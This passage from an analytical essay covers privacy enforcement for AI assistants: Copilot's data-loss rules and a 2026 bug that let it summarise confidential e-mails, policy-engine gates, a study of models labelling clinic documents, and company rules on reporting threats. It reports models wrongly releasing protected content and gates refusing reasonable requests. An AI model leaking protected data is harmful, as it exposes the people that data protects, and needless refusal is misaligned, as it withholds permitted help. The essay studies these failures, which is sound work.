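The protection has gaps. In the April documentation, label-based data-loss rules don't cover calendar invitations or e-mails sent before 2025, and rule changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the user has no right to copy it, unless the company also applies data-loss rules there. Microsoft has been closing some gaps. The April documentation limits the label rules to files in two Microsoft storage services, but Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot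 will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to extend them.

### The labelling fault of early 2026

The third condition failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised e-mails labelled confidential even where companies had data-loss rules against it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders don't appear to have been affected. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and so other people's e-mails too.

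Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, at least thirteen days before the advisory. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident feed don't show when the fault first appeared, or how many organisations or e-mails it affected. Microsoft told the magazine ITPro that it had deployed a "configuration update" for customers worldwide.

In the same statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

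The first point answers a complaint about access, but the companies' rules weren't about access. Copilot can't show people files they aren't allowed to open, so a data-loss rule matters only for content the user *is* authorised to see, which is what Copilot was summarising.

Usage rights would not always have stopped it either, because whoever encrypts an item keeps every right over it, including EXTRACT. If an employee had encrypted her own draft, only the data-loss rule could have kept Copilot from summarising it for her.

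### How a policy engine settles conflicts

In Copilot, an employee's permission to open a file never overrides a data-loss rule. Policy engines, which are programs that check each request against written rules and return "allow" or "deny", apply the same principle more generally. Amazon's policy language, Cedar, has two kinds of rule, permits and bans, and developers can use it to control which tools an AI agent may call. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit matches it and no ban does. A request that matches no permit is therefore denied (prohibitive closure), and a single matching ban overrides any number of permits, however specific or recent they are.

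Suppose Karli works in human resources (HR) and her company writes two rules:

- **Permit:** HR staff may have the assistant summarise personnel files.
- **Ban:** Nobody may have the assistant summarise a file labelled "Highly Confidential".

She asks for a summary of her review. The engine decides as follows:

1. The permit matches, because Karli is in HR and the review is a personnel file.
2. The ban matches, because the review is labelled "Highly Confidential".
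3. One matching ban is enough, so the answer is "deny".

If the label were "Internal", only the permit rule would match, and Karli would get her summary. If Ben from sales asked for the same internal file, neither rule would match, and the engine would refuse because no rule permitted his request.

The company now decides that employees should be able to get summaries of their own reviews. It has to write the exception into the ban itself, so that nobody may have the assistant summarise a "Highly Confidential" file *unless it is a review of the person asking*. The ban then no longer matches Karli's request, and the original permit allows it. Adding a permit for employees' own "Highly Confidential" reviews would change nothing, because the ban would still match her request.

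Ben needs both a rewritten ban and a new permission. Rewriting the ban removes the prohibition on summarising his review, but no existing permission covers him because he isn't in HR. An exception inside a ban therefore works like an undercutter, which removes a prohibition without granting a permission.

The next table compares the engine with SocialBot's Inference Rule 1 and with a logic that ranks rules by a superiority relation. Because Rule 1 handles only one speaker, the comparison assumes that the company states all the rules. It also assumes that the ranked system allows nothing without a strong permission.

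| Situation | Policy engine | Rule 1 | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission and a ban overlap only in part | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless the permission ranks higher |
| A narrower permission comes after the ban | Refuse | Allow | Allow, if the permission ranks higher |
| A narrower permission comes before the ban | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, if the permission ranks higher |
| The ban contains an exception, and a permission covers the case | Allow | Allow | Allow |

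The engine's rule is the crudest of the three, but it suits an organisation where many people write rules. A manager who adds a permit can't accidentally weaken a ban she has never read. A security officer who wants to know what the assistant must never do can look at the bans alone. Under Rule 1 she would also have to check every later permission, and in a ranked system, the ranking.

A user's consent can never lift a ban in such an engine, but that is a problem only if the designer writes default restrictions as bans. The engine already refuses anything that no permit covers, so a default restriction needs no rule, and the designer can make the user's consent a condition in a permit. The designer can then reserve explicit bans for restrictions that consent should never lift. However, ordinary language doesn't distinguish default restrictions from fixed ones. If an assistant stored Karli's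 "Do not share my medical records" as a ban, her later permission to share them with her husband would have no effect.

### A gate between the model and the documents

A policy engine makes its decision outside the language model, so the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to contextual integrity by placing a gate between an assistant and an organisation's documents. An accountable authority, such as a clinic's management, writes the policy, and the assistant receives only documents that the person asking may see.

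Each document has a label that lists the roles allowed to receive it and gives its sensitivity. The gate permits a request only if it passes every check:

1. The person has an active role, such as doctor.
2. The role is valid in the current context. A doctor doing administrative work can't use her medical role.
3. The document's label lists that role.
4. If the document is about a person and sensitive enough, the gate's records link the requester to that person. A doctor can't open the file of a patient who isn't hers.

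The gate doesn't use the wording of a request, so no phrasing can widen access, but it also can't act on a permission the user states. If a patient tells the assistant that her sister may see her test results, the gate's decision stays the same until the authority changes the policy or the underlying records.

The researchers tested the gate on a synthetic clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. The gate permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This shows they built the gate correctly, but not that the policy was good. They note that the remaining risk is in the labels.

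### When a model writes the labels

An organisation with millions of files would be tempted to let a language model label them. Thornton and colleagues tried this with six models, one of them in two settings. They gave each model a document's title, type, subject and text, and general guidance such as "grant the minimum necessary roles". The gate then used the model's labels instead of the human ones.

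The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but did much worse at listing who may receive each one. The last column of the table shows how many decisions varied when a model labelled the same documents five times.

| Model | Role list exactly right | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
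| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models wrongly released information for at most 2.8% of the requests that the policy denies, but many of those requests are easy to refuse, such as an IT contractor asking for a medical record. They wrongly refused between 10% and 39% of the requests that the policy permits. GPT-5.4 released the least and refused by far the most, so the choice of model would have changed the clinic's privacy policy in practice.

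The comparison is a little unfair to the models because a document's text doesn't show which staff the clinic has decided to trust with it. A new employee with the same guidance might also have produced a different list. The researchers acknowledge that, with only one human labeller, they can't distinguish a model's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between people.

The inconsistency is harder to excuse because it doesn't depend on whose labels are right. Opus 4.8 made between 34 and 57 wrong releases, depending on which of the five runs the clinic kept. A majority vote across the runs barely helped Opus, and with Sonnet 5 it produced more wrong releases than any single run. The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may come partly from their settings, since the researchers could reduce randomness in OpenAI's models but not in all of Anthropic's.

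### Rigid refusals and unreliable judgement

Thornton and colleagues also asked the models to judge disclosures directly, with no gate, in 214 cases drawn from court decisions on HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based answer in 87.8% of cases. But the law prohibited only 20 of the disclosures, and the model permitted 11 of those. That is a poor result for a safeguard, though 20 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

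A gate avoids that kind of mistake, but it can refuse reasonable requests. The guidance for the labelling models lists only public materials as something patients may receive. Taken literally, it would keep a patient from getting her own test results through the assistant. The gate also treats each document as a whole, so a billing clerk who needs one code from a record gets either the entire record or nothing. A model could give the clerk the code without the diagnosis, if people could rely on it to do so.

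Enforcement outside the model is not always reliable either. Copilot's label rules failed because of a code error, and such an error can affect every customer who relies on the same check. But these errors are usually easier to repair than those of a model that misjudges one disclosure in eight, which can't be fixed by changing a single line. Microsoft could correct its error for everyone with one update, and the researchers in the clinic study traced each wrong release to a particular field in a label.

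The researchers suggest having a model draft the descriptive parts of a label, a responsible person approve the list of recipients, and the gate enforce the label. They have not tested this arrangement. Its weak point is probably the approval, since an employee who has to check thousands of suggested labels may start approving them without reading them, as people do with confirmation prompts.

Even a perfect gate controls only what reaches the assistant. If Karli may open a file with Jan's diagnosis, the gate lets the assistant read it but can't stop the assistant from putting the diagnosis in an e-mail to the team. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in shared Teams channels, has a similar limitation. It checks whether the person asking has the right to extract a file's text, but Microsoft warns that it doesn't check the rights of everyone else in the channel, so colleagues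 may read a summary of a file they can't open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off, but a data-loss rule can't stop it from summarising a labelled file.

A second check could confirm that everyone receiving an answer has access to the files it came from. The assistant would then have to keep track of its sources, and in a channel of fifty people, one member without access would block the answer for everybody. The assistant could avoid that by replying to Karli privately, leaving her to decide what to pass on.

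## A user's wish for secrecy and rules that require disclosure

A user may also ask for secrecy when a rule calls for disclosure. For example, a man might tell his assistant that he is going to hurt his brother and add, "Tell nobody." A woman might write that she no longer wants to live and ask the assistant to keep it secret. Karli's fifteen-year-old daughter might ask the assistant not to tell her mother what she has been writing about. In each case, someone who knew might be able to prevent harm.

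### The assistant and the company

The assistant can usually follow the instruction the man gives it. It can leave his message out of the e-mails it drafts and urge him to talk to somebody without telling anyone itself. But the company that runs the assistant can read the same message and pass it on. Brinsa (2026) draws this distinction in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, which discusses two cases in which Anthropic reported users to the police.

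At OpenAI, automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. A reviewer therefore learns the man's secret before anyone decides whether to warn his brother, even if the reviewer finds nothing to worry about. If the assistant replied, "This stays between us," it would be promising secrecy on behalf of people who hadn't agreed to it.

### OpenAI's rules in 2025 and 2026

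OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) covers self-harm and threats to others. *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published a month later, added alerts to parents. OpenAI has since changed its approach to all three.

| Situation | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user threatens someone else | OpenAI may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk |
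| An adult is at risk of self-harm | OpenAI doesn't report the user to the police | OpenAI may alert a contact whom the user has named in advance |
| A teenager with a linked parent is at risk | OpenAI alerts the parent to signs of acute distress | Alerts also cover possible eating disorders and accounts deactivated over violence |

The first row changed in two ways. In August 2025 OpenAI only allowed itself to contact the police, whereas OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes doing so as the company's practice. OpenAI also made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

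A case in Canada shows why the criteria matter. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government in February 2026 that in June 2025 the company had banned an account whose owner later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers had considered telling the police but found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI loosened its criteria some months before the letter, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report the same account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

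OpenAI has a separate policy for government requests. From January 2026, it discloses user data to governments only under valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026.

For adults at risk of self-harm, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason in 2025 for not involving the police, and the April 2026 post mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. The main change came on 7 May, with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature is optional and works as follows:

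1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message.

OpenAI tells the contact that the user may have discussed suicide but doesn't share the conversation. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI offers the feature only for personal accounts, so people can't use it in an employer's ChatGPT workspace.

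Parents don't see transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert to a parent describes the type of concern and may point to sources of help. Staff review concerns about self-harm and eating before an alert goes out, though the process may differ for alerts about deactivated accounts, which OpenAI added in July 2026. In 2025, OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent, but the current help page doesn't mention such a step.

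The accounts are linked only after the teenager and the parent both agree. The teenager can unlink them at any time, which stops the alerts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

### How Anthropic's rule differs

Under its September 2026 privacy policy, Anthropic may disclose information to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* contrasts this with the narrower standard in Anthropic's report on government requests, which refers to danger of death or serious physical injury.

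The privacy policy is broader than OpenAI's rule on threats. It covers property, and "any person" could include a user who threatens only herself. It is also weaker, because it permits disclosure but doesn't require it. Brinsa objects that Anthropic hasn't published a threshold for its referrals, so users can't tell how serious a remark must be before staff report it.

In the Florida case, a woman who described her conversations with Claude as a diary wrote in September that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that, as at OpenAI, an automatic flag led to human review and then a report to the police. The woman now faces a felony charge under a law on written threats that another person may view. Because staff can read such conversations, they might meet that description even though a private diary hardly would.

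### When secrecy and a duty to warn conflict

Deontic logic and logics of defeat help to locate the conflict, though none of these sources uses them. A duty to protect someone doesn't always clash with a ban on disclosure. The assistant can give the suicidal woman the number of a crisis line without revealing anything about her. In October 2026 OpenAI announced two other measures that disclose nothing to outsiders: ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence, and the company might pause the account.

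The rules conflict when warning somebody means revealing what the user said. Under the principle of inheritance, a ban on revealing the man's message also bans every act that reveals it, including a report to the police, who could do little without knowing whom he had threatened. The wording of the ban also matters. An alert without a transcript would violate "Tell nobody" but not "Don't show anyone this chat."

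The single-speaker calculi can't rank the company's duty above the man's ban. In a single record, the ban would cancel the duty because it came later and covers every possible report, so anyone planning violence could use two words to stop the company from reporting it. SocialBot would never warn anyone anyway, because it uses norms only to block plans.

A logic with ranked rules can represent the company's policy directly:

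1. If a user asks for secrecy, the company must not reveal what the user said.
2. If reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to someone else, the company must notify the police. Rule 2 outranks rule 1.

The duty to report now overrides the user's wish for secrecy, but only if the reviewers find that its condition is met. Even if the duty had ranked above secrecy in June 2025, it would not have required a report, because OpenAI's reviewers didn't think the facts met the condition. The later change was to that condition, and reordering the rules would not have had the same effect.

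It also matters whether rule 2 requires disclosure or only permits it. If it read "the company *may* notify the police", as OpenAI's did in 2025 and Anthropic's does now, the company could follow both rules by staying silent. Staff could still notify the police despite the user's ban. They could use their judgement in doubtful cases, but the man's brother couldn't rely on a warning.

The next table applies both approaches to the three situations. It assumes that each user has said "Tell nobody" in the chat and that reviewers consider the risk serious enough.

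| Situation | One record, no ranks | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|
| The man threatens his brother | Stay silent | Notify the police |
| The woman has named no contact | Stay silent | Stay silent, because no rule requires disclosure |
| The woman named her sister as a contact last year | Stay silent | Alert the sister, if the earlier permission ranks higher |
| Karli's daughter has a linked account | Stay silent | Alert Karli |

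When rule 2 outweighs the user's wish for secrecy, the wish still counts as a reason to disclose no more than necessary. This fits OpenAI's promise to give parents and emergency services only the information they need to protect a teenager.

### A contact named in advance

When the woman names her sister, she makes an exception to her own secrecy, so the company can warn someone without overruling her. If she had first told ChatGPT to keep her conversations private and then named her sister, the exception would be valid under both the calculus and SocialBot's Rule 1, because a narrower permission came after a broader ban.

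In a crisis, the permission is likely to come first and the ban later. Suppose a user said last year that the assistant could contact her sister in a crisis, and tonight she writes, "Tell nobody." The single-speaker calculi were made for cases like this, where both statements come from the same person, but they give the troubling result that her later, broader ban cancels the permission just when she meant it to apply. The legal maxim that a later general rule doesn't repeal an earlier specific one would preserve the permission.

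OpenAI's announcement describes removing a contact in the settings but doesn't mention any way to stop an alert by objecting in the chat. In a logic where some rules override others, a designer could express such a policy by ranking the advance permission above anything the user says in conversation. Removing the contact would then delete the permission, so it could no longer override the ban on sharing.

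This division seems sensible because a remark made in despair is weak evidence that she has reconsidered, whereas opening the settings takes some deliberation. But she may have a good reason to object, for instance if her sister has started to threaten her. ChatGPT's notice that it may contact the sister gives her a chance to act on that reason. Someone determined that nobody should intervene gets the same chance, and no ranking can distinguish between the two users.

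The daughter's case is less clearly an exception she made herself. She accepted the link, but perhaps because Karli insisted. The alert is easier to justify by a parent's responsibility for a child than by the daughter's consent, and if it rests on that responsibility, it needs a ranked rule.

### What users consider acceptable

The survey by Tran and colleagues offers some evidence on how much consent matters to users. The researchers gave their 300 participants vignettes about sharing chatbot data. They varied seven features, including the recipient, purpose, type of content and location, and estimated how each affected people's judgements.

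Only informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made a significant difference. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no significant difference. The result for recipients is surprising if contextual integrity is right that a new recipient creates a new flow to assess. But recipients may still matter, since a survey of this size could miss a small effect.

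Participants also refused to give a chatbot their search history, e-mails or access to their devices, even in return for premium features worth $200. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT and over a third had discussed their finances, although they doubted that these conversations would stay private.

Alerting a contact named in advance fits these preferences because the user has consented, but a report to the police fits them badly because it happens without consent and is useless without a name. However, preferences about research and advertising are a poor guide to what people want in an emergency. Someone who objects to a hospital studying her conversations might still want it to know that she is about to kill herself, or that another user is about to attack her.

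### Prevented harm, false alarms and candour

British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack. A warning might have prevented it, but nobody can know what the police would have done eight months earlier about an account that showed no definite plan. Tom's Hardware describes another case, in which OpenAI reported a man in Florida who had written about killing his former girlfriend. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill, and he received eight years' probation. His plea shows that the threat was a crime, but not that he would have carried it out.

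Other reports turn out to be false alarms. In November 2026 a man in South Korea threatened in a chat with Claude to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), Anthropic sent his messages to the FBI, and Korean police traced him and searched his home. They found no explosives and concluded there was no danger. He told them he had been swearing at Claude as a joke because he disliked its answers. The police were still considering whether to charge him.

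False alarms are hard to avoid because real plans for violence are so rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose one in a million is dangerous, and an automatic detector finds 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 900 million users, it would flag 891 dangerous ones and about nine million harmless ones. Human review can remove most of these mistakes, but only by letting staff read the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

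OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown by outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that there is no baseline for comparison. The figure suggests that referrals are very rare relative to the number of users, but it does not show how many prevented harm or sent officers to someone who was joking. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

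CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* also cites a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that it would sometimes alarm parents needlessly, arguing that this was better than staying silent. That argument is reasonable when the parent will respond with concern, but weaker when the parent is the cause of the teenager's distress. Parents who rely on the alerts may also watch less closely, as can happen with confirmation prompts.

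How much disclosure reduces candour is harder to measure. Writing in the online magazine Futurism, Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report threats. Anger doesn't show that people will confide less, but it would be unsurprising if some did. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT for fear of exposure misses the referral to a crisis line as well as the alert. This is a good argument for treating self-harm differently from threats to others, as OpenAI does, because the person who loses the help is the person the disclosure would protect.

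An assistant can at least answer a request for secrecy truthfully. It could tell the woman that it won't mention her message to other people, but that staff may read it and may contact her sister if they think her life is in danger. She might then stop writing, but if she continues, she will know who may learn what she wrote.
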